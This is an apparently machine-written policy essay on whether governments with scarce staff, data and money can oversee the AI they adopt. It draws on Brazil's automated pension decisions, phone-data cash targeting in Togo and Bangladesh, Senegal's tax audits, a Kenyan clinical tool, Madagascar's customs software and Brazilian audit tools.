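# Whether low-capacity states can oversee the AI they adopt to compensate for low capacity

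## State capacity, oversight and the terms of the question

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose which tax returns to audit, decide who receives benefits, advise clinicians and answer citizens' questions. Many of the governments adopting it lack trained staff, money and reliable records, and hope that software will make up for part of the shortage. The software still needs oversight, which means knowing which systems are running, testing whether they work, correcting wrong decisions, and being able to change or stop a system. That work also takes staff, money and records, so the states with the most reason to adopt AI may be the least able to oversee it.

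Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS), which pays pensions, maternity pay and disability benefits and serves around 37 million people, has long had more claims than its caseworkers can read. Nicolás and Sampaio (2024), in *Balancing efficiency and public interest*, report a union's estimate that the agency needed at least 30,000 staff to handle its backlog, when it had about 19,500. In September 2017 the INSS began deciding some claims automatically, starting with old-age pensions for urban workers, and has added other benefits since.

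The software checks the claimant's answers against government databases, notes which documents the claimant attached without reading them, and tags the claim with codes. Staff register combinations of codes and answers as "scenarios". Each scenario has a preset action, which is to send the claim on for an automatic decision, ask for a document, or refuse the claim. Most of this is rule-based software rather than AI, though a machine-learning tool groups similar pending claims to find new scenarios.

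In its *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), the Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), the federal executive's internal auditor, examined who oversaw the software. It found that the software refused 869,558 claims in 2022, more than four times as many as the year before, and granted 455,829. In an agency of 19,510, two civil servants worked directly on automatic decisions, or twelve counting managers and supporting units. The benefits directorate had asked for thirty more supervisory posts and got twelve, spread over all its work. Caseworkers could report errors on a form, and 348 reports came in over ten months. One employee read them, on no fixed schedule, and the auditors could not tell from the log whether anyone had fixed the faults. Staff tested new scenarios before launch, but nobody checked the quality of the decisions that followed.

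Two years later, not much had changed. INSS's *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026), a report by the agency's own auditors, counted 543,419 automatic decisions on six benefits in the first half of 2025, including 280,231 refusals. The only performance indicator was still the share of claims that the software decided. A 90-day pilot of quality checks, which the agency set up in March 2025, had shown no results by the time the auditors finished their tests. The auditors also examined 261 refused claims and found that in 78 cases the claimant had applied again, in one case ten times. Some refusals were therefore probably adding to the queue that the software was meant to shorten.

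Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), the external auditor that reports to Congress, estimated that 10.94% of automatic refusals in 2024 were wrong, compared with 13.20% of manual ones, according to Imenes (2025). Folhapress, a Brazilian news agency, dates the manual figure to 2023 and the automatic one to January–May 2024, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that automation made decisions worse. The INSS had no way of its own to check whether it had, and no routine for finding wrong refusals. If the TCU's rate still held in the first half of 2025, roughly 30,000 automatic refusals in that period were wrong.

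### State capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided. In *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann called this infrastructural power, the ability to reach into society and put decisions into practice across the whole territory. He distinguished it from despotic power, which is what rulers may do without negotiating with anyone. A government with plenty of despotic power but little infrastructural power can decree a national benefit system and still have no register of who lives where.

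In *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson divide state capacity into fiscal capacity, the ability to raise taxes, and legal capacity, the ability to enforce contracts and protect property. In their model, a government builds up both by investing in advance, without knowing who will hold power when the benefits arrive. Oversight staff look like the same kind of investment, because today's government pays for them and the main benefit is that a later minister avoids a scandal.

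Francis Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) argues that the quality of a bureaucracy depends on both its capacity (money, expertise, professional staff) and its autonomy (freedom from detailed political instruction). Officials need enough autonomy to use their judgment but not so much that they answer to nobody, and the best amount rises with capacity. This matters for AI because a skilled testing team is of limited use if it has no say over a political target. The INSS had a target of deciding 55% of claims automatically by the end of 2025, but no corresponding target for accuracy.

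In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock define capability in terms of implementation, meaning whether an organisation can get its own people to do the right thing at the right time. They also popularised two terms for failed reform: isomorphic mimicry, which is copying the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, and premature load bearing, which is giving an institution tasks beyond its strength. Their definition is the most useful one for judging oversight because it focuses on the implementation gap, the difference between what a law or policy requires and what officials do. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation on growth in developing countries, takes the same view in its blog post *AI needs to focus on the systems that drive development*, which calls implementation the binding constraint in much of the developing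 world. The centre is hopeful that AI can ease that constraint, but warns that AI without data protection, oversight or appeals can magnify dysfunction instead.

State capacity is hard to measure because it can't be observed directly. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman combined about twenty existing indicators for 1960 to 2015, including tax revenue, census frequency and expert ratings of the bureaucracy. The indicators cover revenue raising, coercion and administration. Hanson and Sigman assume that a single unobserved quantity underlies all the indicators, and they estimate the value that best accounts for each country's scores in each year, with a margin of uncertainty. These estimates are good for comparing countries over decades, but a minister can't use a single national figure to determine whether the benefits agency is able to audit an algorithm.

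Another weakness of digital capacity indexes is that they can rate institutions without measuring their effects. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines the leading framework for scoring national cybersecurity capacity, which assessors have applied more than 120 times in over 85 countries. The scores come mainly from workshops with officials, regulators, firms and civil-society groups. A country can score well for having a public awareness campaign even if the campaign reached no one. AI-readiness indexes work in much the same way, although overseeing AI is a different task from cybersecurity. They also agree poorly with each other. A comparison of seven of them, cited by Albayaydh and Flechais, found average correlations of only 33 to 47 percent.

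A more direct approach is to give an agency a task and see how it performs. Alberto Chong and colleagues did this in *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014). They posted ten letters to non-existent business addresses in each of 159 countries and waited for the post offices to return them, as an international convention requires. About 60% came back, after more than six months on average. The test covers only one service, but it measures performance, whereas an index would measure whether a postal law exists.

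Capacity also varies widely within a country. Erin McDonnell's *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020) documents highly effective offices inside otherwise weak states, including some in Ghana. Tax offices are often the strong ones. Many African governments have moved tax collection into semi-autonomous authorities with their own pay scales, but left welfare ministries on ordinary civil-service terms. The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, describes tax authorities as "savvy AI adopters", both for answering taxpayers and for enforcement. Brazil does not rank among the weakest states on national indexes, and its auditors could draw samples, match databases and publish unflattering results, but the office running the INSS's automatic decisions had two people. A "low-capacity state" is therefore best understood as a state, or an agency within one, that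 regularly fails to carry out its own rules because it lacks staff, data, money or authority.

### The four tasks of oversight

The parts of oversight call on different resources, and an agency may manage one of them and fail at another.

| Task | Staff | Data | Money | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what runs | A named owner for each system; a small central office | A register of systems, their purpose, supplier and current rules | Low but permanent | Power to make agencies and suppliers disclose |
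| Testing it | Experienced caseworkers; someone who can draw a sample | Case files, and correct answers from an independent source | Caseworkers' hours; fieldwork where records are poor | Access to files, logs and the supplier's system |
| Correcting individual decisions | Officials with the time and discretion to overrule | The reasons for the decision; the claimant's own evidence | Grows with the number of complaints | A right to reasons and appeal; power to reverse and repay |
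| Changing or stopping it | Engineers; managers; caseworkers to take over | Documentation, logs and earlier versions | Contract changes; a fallback process | Contract rights; power to suspend |

Keeping track of which systems are running is mostly clerical work, but agencies skip it. The INSS's auditors found that nobody had formally documented the scenarios. They also found the software deciding claims for a special pension for children with congenital Zika syndrome, a benefit that the agency's own automation rules did not cover. Outsiders knew even less, and when Nicolás and Sampaio filed a freedom-of-information request about the AI behind the decisions, the government refused, citing system security.

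Testing requires ground truth, the correct answer for each case, established independently of the system. The number of cases needed is manageable. If an overseer expects about 11% of refusals to be wrong and wants to know the figure to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, the standard formula n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e², with p = 0.11 and e = 0.02, gives about 940 files. That number barely depends on how many refusals the agency issues. Getting the same precision for each of six benefits takes about 5,600 files, and an experienced caseworker has to decide each one afresh.

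Poor records make this harder. The INSS relies on a national register of jobs and contributions in which, Nicolás and Sampaio report, the TCU found 24.3 million personal entries with incomplete, invalid or inconsistent information. Rechecking a claim against the same register will reproduce the first error, so the tester has to look at payslips or call an employer. Matching databases takes less work and catches some inclusion errors, where the agency accepts someone who is not entitled. The CGU found 144 automatic grants to people whom other records listed as dead before the benefit began. But a match against the list of people receiving benefits will not find exclusion errors, where the agency refuses someone who is entitled, because those people are not on the list.

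Correcting individual decisions involves human review, in which an official checks an automated output, and redress, through which a person gets a wrong decision put right and its harm repaired. Rest of World's *Brazil’s AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025) reports that the system immediately rejected the retirement claim of Josélia de Brito, a former sugarcane worker, because it identified her as a man. Any official who met her could have corrected the error quickly. Most people in her position never reach an appeals board. Nicolás and Sampaio report 50,464 appeals against automatic decisions in 2022, equal to about 6% of that year's automatic refusals. That is barely half the error rate the TCU later estimated, so unless 2022 was a much better year, many people with a good case did not appeal.

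A successful appeal also reverses only one refusal and leaves its cause in place. Refusals of maternity pay on the ground that the mother had not stopped working rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and the software issued 51,883 of them. The CGU traced the increase to a yes-or-no question on the form, which applicants could read as asking whether they had left work for good. The refusals will continue until someone rewrites that question.

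That requires someone with the power to change the system. *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (Grupo JML, 2026) reports that the TCU used its power in June 2026, when it gave the INSS 180 days to start notifying claimants of gaps in their records that could be lowering their benefit. Stopping a system is harder than amending it. If the INSS had switched off its software in the first half of 2025, more than half a million claims would have gone back to caseworkers, and the INSS had automated because it had too few of them. A legal power to suspend a system is of little use to an agency that has kept no staff to take over the work. The World Bank says that AI needs a permanent team and standing funds, and that governments that pay for it as a one-off project risk paying again to repair it.

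### Predictive, generative and agentic AI

An overseer's task depends on the kind of system. Predictive AI uses past cases to estimate a score or category for a new one, such as the chance that a tax return understates income. Its overseer needs later, independently established outcomes to compare with the estimates. Generative AI produces content such as text or images, including replies to citizens' questions. Because there are many acceptable answers and many bad ones, its overseer needs people who know the subject and the local language to keep reading samples as the supplier updates the model. Agentic AI carries out a series of actions in other systems, such as requesting a document and then closing a claim. Its overseer needs a log of every action, tight limits on what the system may access or change, and a way to halt it and undo what it has done.

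The World Bank finds that governments in lower-income countries currently rely overwhelmingly on predictive AI. This makes oversight somewhat easier, because a prediction can turn out to be right or wrong, which is often not true of a paragraph of advice. A general chatbot is also harder to track than a tax-scoring model, because an official who pastes a claimant's letter into a free chatbot leaves no contract or budget line that could be recorded in a register.

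### The state's own systems and the private market

Overseeing the AI that a state uses differs from regulating the AI that private firms sell or use. A ministry that runs a system can, in principle, inspect its own files, require access to the logs in the contract, and end the system's use by internal order. A regulator dealing with a bank's credit-scoring model or a foreign company's chatbot needs a statute for each of those powers, and has to use them against firms that may have better lawyers and no office in the country. The World Bank discusses governments as users and as regulators in separate chapters, and it warns regulators that without enforcement capacity their rules will apply only on paper.

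Whether low-capacity states can oversee the AI they adopt is mainly a question about the government as a user of AI rather than as a regulator. The two roles overlap, since most governments buy their systems from private suppliers and a data protection authority typically has jurisdiction over both ministries and companies. Both roles also draw on the same few people. How much scarce expertise a state needs to check its own systems is disputed, but a government with three officials who understand model testing has to decide whether they spend the year drafting a national AI law or examining the benefits system it already runs.

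## What AI has added where staff and data are scarce

Much of the World Bank's hope for AI in public services is that software can make up for scarce staff and records, and radiology is one of its clearest examples. Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, compared with 104 in high-income countries. Software now often matches specialists at finding abnormalities in medical images, and the World Health Organization has recommended it for tuberculosis screening since 2021. For many patients in the poorest countries, the alternative to software is probably an X-ray that no specialist reads.

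### The case for substitution

AI can replace inspection time as well as expert judgement. *Delivering AI Impact* (2026), by the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation that advises governments, describes a pilot in the Philippines that used software to search satellite images for landslides. The pilot extended the country's landslide inventory from 0.3% to 19% of its land area and cut the analysis time from a week to two hours.

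AI can also take over skilled clerical work. In Zambia, staff use 300-page manuals to match labour-survey answers to job and industry codes. The International Growth Centre (IGC) gave the same task to a language model. The IGC's *From promise to practice* reports that the model did better than human coders on industries and broad occupations, and could save about 130 workdays a year, or roughly half of one employee's time.

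AI may also add capacity through translation. India's agriculture ministry runs a chatbot that answers farmers' questions about an income-support scheme in 11 languages. According to the World Bank, the chatbot handled about 2.7 million queries in the 186 days after the ministry added AI, nearly seven times what staff could have processed by hand. The figure shows that farmers used the chatbot, but not how often its answers were right.

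All of these uses depend on things that a low-capacity state may also lack. The World Bank separates "front-end" AI, which thousands of teachers, nurses or citizens use directly, from "back-end" AI, which a few specialists run on central records. Front-end tools need devices, connectivity and training for everyone who uses them, while back-end tools need good data, including past cases that someone has judged correctly. A tax office that has audited few firms, or audited them badly, has few reliable cases for training an algorithm.

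Whether a tool is worth buying can depend on the equipment already in place. In Maharashtra, where clinics were already taking X-rays, an Indian government assessment found tuberculosis software cheaper and more accurate than human readers. In Nigeria, screening camps had to pay for portable X-ray machines as well as software licences. Adding the software to a symptom check there found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly.

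In a press release for its report, the World Bank (2026) says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if they close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality. The Tony Blair Institute argues that poorer countries can "leapfrog" because they have fewer old systems to replace, but adds that AI works only where governments have the institutional and digital foundations. These conditions greatly weaken both claims, because weak institutions are a large part of what AI is supposed to make up for.

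Both organisations also have a stake in the argument. The World Bank finances and advises the governments it addresses. The Tony Blair Institute was a partner in the Philippine landslide project and helped Rwanda write its policy on AI in health, and it presents both as examples to follow. Suppliers stand to gain most directly. The World Bank warns that AI companies are selling below cost to win market share, so a tool that is cheap during a pilot may cost more later.

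### Cash transfers in Togo and Bangladesh

Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, when COVID-19 lockdowns stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. The government first used the voter roll, which lists occupations, to pay informal workers around the capital. It then wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons (its smallest districts), and had enough money to pay 29% of the people in those cantons.

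Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped choose the recipients. Satellite images gave an estimate of each canton's wealth. The national statistics office then surveyed 8,915 phone users in the eligible areas. Their answers went into a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's consumption from easily observed traits such as its possessions. An algorithm learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty in this sample and scored other subscribers on their phone records. People with low enough scores could register by phone and receive mobile money.

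The phone method did better than the alternatives but still wrongly excluded 53% of the poorest 29%. The two geographic methods the government had considered would have excluded 61% and 67%, and a random draw about 70%. These figures rely on a rough measure of poverty, a proxy means test that captures only about 48% of the variation in consumption.

The survey also covered only phone users, and many poor people dropped out at other stages. In rural areas, 71% of men and 33% of women owned a phone in 2018–19. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible areas tried to sign up, and 72% of them succeeded, after four attempts on average. If poor voters tried and succeeded at the same rates as everyone else, and the algorithm recognised 47% of those who signed up, the programme paid about one in seven poor voters in those areas.

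Aiken and colleagues also simulated a national programme, in which the phone method missed 50% of the poorest and a proxy means test based on a full, up-to-date household register missed 37%. Togo could not have used that test in 2020 because it had no such register.

Researchers made that comparison in the field in Bangladesh. GiveDirectly, a charity that had also worked on Novissi, used phone data to choose about 22,000 recipients in Cox's Bazar, a southern district, aiming for the poorest 21% of households. Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues counted 106,000 households and measured consumption in about 5,000 of them for *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*. The World Bank reports that the phone method found 32% of the poor households, against 52% for a proxy means test and 21% for a random draw. Phone use was a poor guide to poverty there, and 6% of households could not be linked to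 any phone records.

GiveDirectly says its method "rivaled traditional surveys on accuracy", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 20 percentage points. Its claim that the method was more accurate than asking communities to pick the poorest households is better supported, though people were more satisfied with the community method and thought it fairer.

The phone method's main advantage is its lower cost. Blumenstock and colleagues estimate that it costs about $46,600 regardless of how many households it screens, compared with $52,900 plus $1.25 per household for the proxy means test. For 100,000 households, the saving is about $131,000. That would pay for fewer than 1,000 extra transfers, even at $136 each, the smaller of two amounts reported for the programme. The proxy means test, by contrast, would have found roughly 4,000 more poor households. Most of the phone method's cost was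 for a consumption survey of 5,000 households, which was needed to train the algorithm. A model trained in one country does not work in another, so each government would need to run its own survey.

Phone data look better when a programme has little money for each household it must screen. Blumenstock and colleagues compared surveys and phone data using data on social assistance in 95 countries. Surveys did better in 66 countries and phone data in 10, while the result in the other 19 depended on the cost of a survey. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) say in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* that phone targeting would be best for "up to 30%" of countries, a figure that includes both the 10 and the 19.

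### Tax audits in Senegal

Tax auditing looks like a good use for an algorithm, because a tax office has records on thousands of firms but can inspect only a few. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in Senegal's annual audit programme. Inspectors chose half of the firms to audit, and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half using newly digitised tax records.

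The inspectors chose audits much better than the algorithm did. The algorithm's choices were 18 percentage points less likely to be audited and uncovered 89% less evasion. They were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption, even though reducing corruption is a common reason for taking such choices away from officials. Inspectors may have put less effort into cases they had not picked, which would make the algorithm look worse than it was. But the researchers estimated that even a more sophisticated machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

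They attribute this to the complexity of the task, the limited data, and the fact that inspectors know things about firms that are not in the records. The algorithm was supposed to save Senegal's scarce inspection time by choosing better targets, but choosing well turned out to depend on what the inspectors knew.

Better predictions would not have been enough if nobody acted on them. According to the World Bank, software that identifies fictitious firms or illegal clearing in the Amazon achieves little, even when its warnings are accurate, if enforcement agencies lack the resources to respond.

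### Clinical advice in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Since January 2025, some of these officers have used AI Consult, which sends their notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal during the visit. Clinicians must read a warning before continuing after a red signal, but they still make every decision.

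*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a random sample of 5,666. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its staff were co-authors. The physicians rated written notes, so the tool could have made the care look better than it was by improving the notes.

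Penda had years of preparation before it introduced the tool. It had used electronic records since 2017. An earlier system of simple automated reminders, together with other quality work, had raised adherence to clinical guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Even so, in the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's serious warnings left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see them. Penda responded by coaching clinicians, having a respected colleague in each clinic promote the tool, and scoring each clinician on how often they left a red warning in place.

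In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured outcomes for 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

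The tool improved the notes. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run. The $0.04 leaves out the records system and the staff who supported it.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 of the red warnings. The experts rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice in full in only 20% of cases, and the experts judged 72% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Since most of the advice was sound, the usual mistake was probably to disregard it. By contrast, the World Bank cites a Nigerian study in which health workers liked the advice they received but could not tell good advice from bad. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so newer ones would probably give better advice, but it is less clear whether clinicians would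 make better use of it.

The trial had an ethics committee, an independent safety board and a panel of six physicians. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool fell outside its remit. A health ministry that rolled out a similar tool as a routine service would not have the trial's checks unless it set them up itself.

Few other tools have been tested even this much. The World Bank describes a review that found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline staff with real patients in a low-resource setting, and only 17 of those measured the tool's effect on health or on the quality or cost of care.

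### What governments use AI for, and what obstructs it

Most of the AI that lower-income governments buy is less visible than a clinical assistant. The World Bank used a language model to identify AI contracts among about 6.1 million public procurement contracts. Across all countries, 88.7% of the AI systems were for governments' internal work and only 7.6% used generative AI. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, the main internal uses were decision support, the analysis of satellite and map data, and environmental monitoring and early warning. The sample includes only 338 contracts for internal systems from low-income countries, compared with 11,156 from high-income ones, and leaves out AI that governments build themselves, receive from donors or use for free.

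The World Bank sent authorities in 129 economies a survey on the obstacles to adopting AI, and digital agencies or their equivalents in 57 completed its core module. For services that deal directly with the public, the main obstacles were a lack of skills among staff and citizens, poor connectivity and weak support for local languages. More than 75% of respondents from low- and lower-middle-income economies called language an important barrier, so AI translation is least promising in some of the places that need it most. For internal systems, the main obstacle was data.

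Only 24 of the 57 economies were low- or lower-middle-income, so a single government's answer changes that group's results by about four percentage points. More than half of the invited governments did not answer the core module, and those that did may well be the better organised ones. Most respondents were agencies responsible for promoting digital government, which may find it easier to report a shortage of skills or bandwidth than a failed project. The survey is a reasonable guide to what officials see as obstacles, but not to how common each obstacle is across poorer countries.

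### What doing without AI would have cost

Whether a government should accept an imperfect system depends on what it would otherwise do. In Togo, the evaluation assumed 60,000 payments in the rural phase. About 28,000 would have gone to people among the poorest 29% with phone targeting, compared with 20,000 to 23,000 with the geographic methods. Rejecting the algorithm would have meant paying 5,000 to 8,000 fewer poor people in the middle of a pandemic. A household register would have served them better, but the government had no time to build one.

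The case for using AI is weaker where a better alternative is available. In Bangladesh, survey teams could visit households, and using phone data instead meant missing thousands of poor families. In Senegal, the treasury would have lost nothing without the algorithm and would probably have collected more revenue. At Penda, the trial's estimates for going without the tool range from about 13 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one fewer. Notes would also have been worse, and spending on antibiotics slightly higher.

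The successful uses also needed some of the input they were meant to replace. Togo lacked data on poverty, and its algorithm worked because the statistics office first surveyed nearly 9,000 people. Aiken and colleagues found that when the model or the phone records were about 18 months out of date, the share of payments going to the poor fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as the phone method had gained over geographic targeting. A government that keeps using such a system has to keep paying for surveys to retrain it and to find out whom it is missing.

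## Whether overseeing AI takes the same capacity that is missing

A government that adopts AI because it can't afford regular surveys may not be able to afford the surveys that keep the AI accurate. The same worry applies to oversight in general, and it gives a simple argument for pessimism:

1. A state adopts AI because it lacks staff, data and money.
2. Overseeing AI takes staff, data and money.
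3. So the state can't oversee the AI it adopts.

Lack of capacity explains only some of the adoption of AI by states. It explains adoption at the INSS, but not at many tax authorities, which are also keen adopters. Other agencies adopted AI without a particular shortage in mind. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, a paper from the auditing organisation Eticas, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) write that many of the systems they assessed in poorer countries were "technology-first", built to demonstrate what AI can do. But an agency that bought a system to impress a donor can be just as short of people to check it, and that shortage is enough reason to doubt its oversight.

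Overseeing AI takes staff, data and money, but a shortage of these is a reason for pessimism only if oversight needs about as much of the scarce resource as the original work did. An agency that is ten thousand caseworkers short can still have three good ones to spare for testing. Data are harder to spare than staff, because an agency with unreliable records has no reliable ones to set aside for the testers.

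### Measuring errors and correcting them

Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 automated decisions a year and 5% of them are wrong. By the same formula as for the INSS's refusals, estimating that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes a random sample of

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 files.

An officer who decides 20 files a day would need about 91 days for this, less than half a working year. Re-checking every file would take 50,000 officer-days, or a year's work for about 230 people.

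An agency that makes 10,000 decisions a year would need to read about 1,540 files, and one that makes ten million would need to read about 1,825, because precision depends far more on how many files officers read than on how many decisions the agency makes. Measurement therefore takes the least work per decision in the large programmes that can do the most harm.

The agency could correct the 91 or so wrong decisions it found in the sample, but about 49,900 others would remain, and it would not know which they were. It can prevent many errors at once where they share a cause. If a third of the errors in the sample came from one badly worded question, like the one behind the INSS's maternity-pay refusals, rewriting that question would prevent more than 16,000 errors a year. The agency would still have to find and reopen the cases it had already got wrong.

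The 91-day estimate also assumes that the correct answer is in the file. If one file in ten needed a day's visit to the claimant, the sample would take about 265 officer-days. Officers make mistakes too, as the TCU's figure for manual refusals at the INSS shows. If reviewers wrongly marked 3% of correct decisions as errors, they would add almost three percentage points to the measured error rate, and reading more files would not remove the bias. A second officer could decide each file independently, but that would double the officer time.

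An audit that samples records will miss people who aren't in them. Even a perfect audit of Novissi's payment decisions would have missed everyone who lacked a phone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give the example of migrant children missing from a country's administrative registries, and argue that evaluators have to model such groups separately. That usually means finding them in person, which costs far more than pulling files.

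Errors in small groups are hard to detect even when the records include those groups. A group that makes up 2% of cases would contribute only about 37 of the 1,825 files. If the error rate for that group were 10%, twice the average, officers would find two or fewer errors among the 37 about a quarter of the time, and would probably see nothing unusual. The agency can draw extra files from the group only if its records identify the members, and many agencies don't record language or ethnicity.

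An agency with usable files and a few experienced caseworkers can learn its overall error rate, but it is much less likely to be able to correct every error or find the people its records leave out.

### Computerised customs in Madagascar

Optimists reply that automation leaves less to oversee, because software applies the same rule to everyone, records what it does and removes decisions for which officials might take bribes. Madagascar's customs service is a good test of this argument, although its software was an ordinary customs system, used by more than 100 customs agencies, rather than AI. Customs collects nearly half of the country's tax revenue, mostly at the port of Toamasina, where about 16 inspectors check importers' declarations. The software was supposed to assign each declaration to an inspector at random, allowing for workload, so that the brokers who file declarations could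 not choose a friendly inspector.

*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) compares how often each inspector handled each broker's declarations with what random assignment would have produced. About 10% of declarations had gone to an inspector in breach of the random-assignment rule. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and reported fraud less often. The researchers estimate that the port would have collected about 3% more tax without the scheme. They did not observe any bribes, but they argue that brokers were paying IT staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted. If so, the software had moved discretion from the inspectors to the people who ran it.

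Ordinary performance figures would have made the inspectors most involved in the scheme look like top performers. Although they under-taxed the most valuable declarations, they tended to collect more tax per declaration than their colleagues because they were getting more of these declarations.

After seeing the early results, the director general of customs sanctioned several inspectors, suspended the head of the IT department, and had GasyNet, an organisation outside customs, take over assigning declarations. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared from November 2017 but came back about four months later. IT staff had apparently learned to switch off the automatic message that notified GasyNet of each new declaration, and 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, about 7%, never reached GasyNet. Tax revenue rose in the first months of the reform, but the gains did not last.

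The optimists are right that software leaves traces. Catching the second scheme only required comparing a list of the declarations GasyNet had assigned with a list of those that had cleared customs, which almost any agency could do. But somebody outside the IT department had to hold one of the lists, and somebody senior had to act on the result. Chalendard and colleagues thank the director general for pursuing the reforms "at high personal cost". In a separate randomised trial in Madagascar's customs, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that better information helped curb fraud, but corruption seemed to weaken the effect.

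The people who run an automated system can defeat a sampling check if they also supply the list of its decisions, because they can leave out the ones they don't want anyone to read. An overseer needs a list from another source, such as bank or treasury payment records. Refusals don't produce payments, so to check those it would need the original log of applications.

### AI as a tool for overseers

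A more ambitious reply is that AI can do some of the overseeing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes this argument about the United States. Caputo argues that governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to understand what the experts have done. They end up checking whether an agency followed the right procedure because they can't tell whether it reached the right answer. AI could make an agency's decisions easier to understand by summarising long records, answering questions about them, and showing which assumptions a decision depends on.

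Caputo also argues that the cost of oversight can grow more slowly than the number of decisions, because one evaluation of a system covers every case it handles. A correction to a shared algorithm also reaches all of those cases, while correcting one human adjudicator does little for the cases that thousands of others decide. This is plausible and agrees with the sampling arithmetic. But a faulty update spreads just as widely, so the agency has to test again after every significant change.

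The proposal also assumes that the state already has a good deal of capacity. Agencies would keep a file on each system covering its purpose, data, test results and updates, auditors would check the system, and courts would check that the audit took place. Caputo recommends audit rights, systems that agencies can move to another supplier, and "in-house evaluative capacity" to stop suppliers from gaining too much power over agencies. US federal agencies already report more than 3,600 uses of AI in a central inventory. An agency that has never written down what its software does, as auditors found at the INSS, has much less for an AI assistant to read.

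Brazil's auditors have used software of this kind for years, mainly to check public purchasing. The CGU has about 1,157 audit staff and faces around 500 new tenders a day. Its ALICE system searches the tender documents for suspicious clauses, checks bidders against some 40 government databases, compares prices with past purchases, and emails warnings to auditors and purchasing bodies. Borges, Belga and colleagues report in *ALICE* that an audit prompted by one of these warnings can take as little as 8 days, against an average of 400 for a conventional audit. Comparing the fastest case with an average exaggerates the gain, and an audit of one warning probably covers less ground. Still, no staff of that size could read every tender, so the software gives the CGU coverage it could not otherwise have.

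The CGU needed capacity to run ALICE before ALICE could add any. It shelved the tool for a time in 2016 because of technical and organisational problems. According to Borges and colleagues, ALICE recovered with support from senior managers, better infrastructure and a committee of purchasing experts. Staff now review the automated tests and switch off those that perform badly, and auditors have to confirm or reject each warning.

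The TCU has gone further and is using language models. Its *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a presentation to other audit institutions, describes a pilot in two TCU departments and six state and municipal audit courts. One model sorts purchases into categories, another compares prices, and a third reviews the categories each week. People approve any changes to the categories. One TCU department reported completing four investigations in three hours, the time one used to take, and inspectors in Mato Grosso do Sul confirmed a case of overpricing on site.

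The TCU gives the tool a "success rate" of 70–75%, which it calls the best balance between cost and value, but it never defines success. It uses the figure in one place for how well the tool reads scanned documents, some of poor quality, and in another for the tool as a whole. The presentation also doesn't estimate how many irregularities the tool misses. User feedback consisted of informal comments, and the TCU was still building a form for structured ratings. One of Brazil's most capable audit institutions had therefore expanded its coverage faster than its ability to measure how accurate the tool was.

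Finding problems faster also doesn't guarantee that anyone deals with them. Menezes (2022) credits the TCU's use of ALICE with preventing about R$291 million of improper spending between 2017 and 2020, but found that few officials faced consequences for fraud or corruption as a result. The cost of building such tools may now matter less for countries without them, since the TCU has shared the source code of its audit chatbot more than 136 times, but those countries would still need auditors to confirm what the software finds.

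### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Using AI to check purchases is different from using AI to check another AI system. Suppose an agency uses one language model to decide claims and another to review the decisions. The second model would catch most of the errors if the two made mistakes independently, but it will approve many of them if both tend to fail on the same cases.

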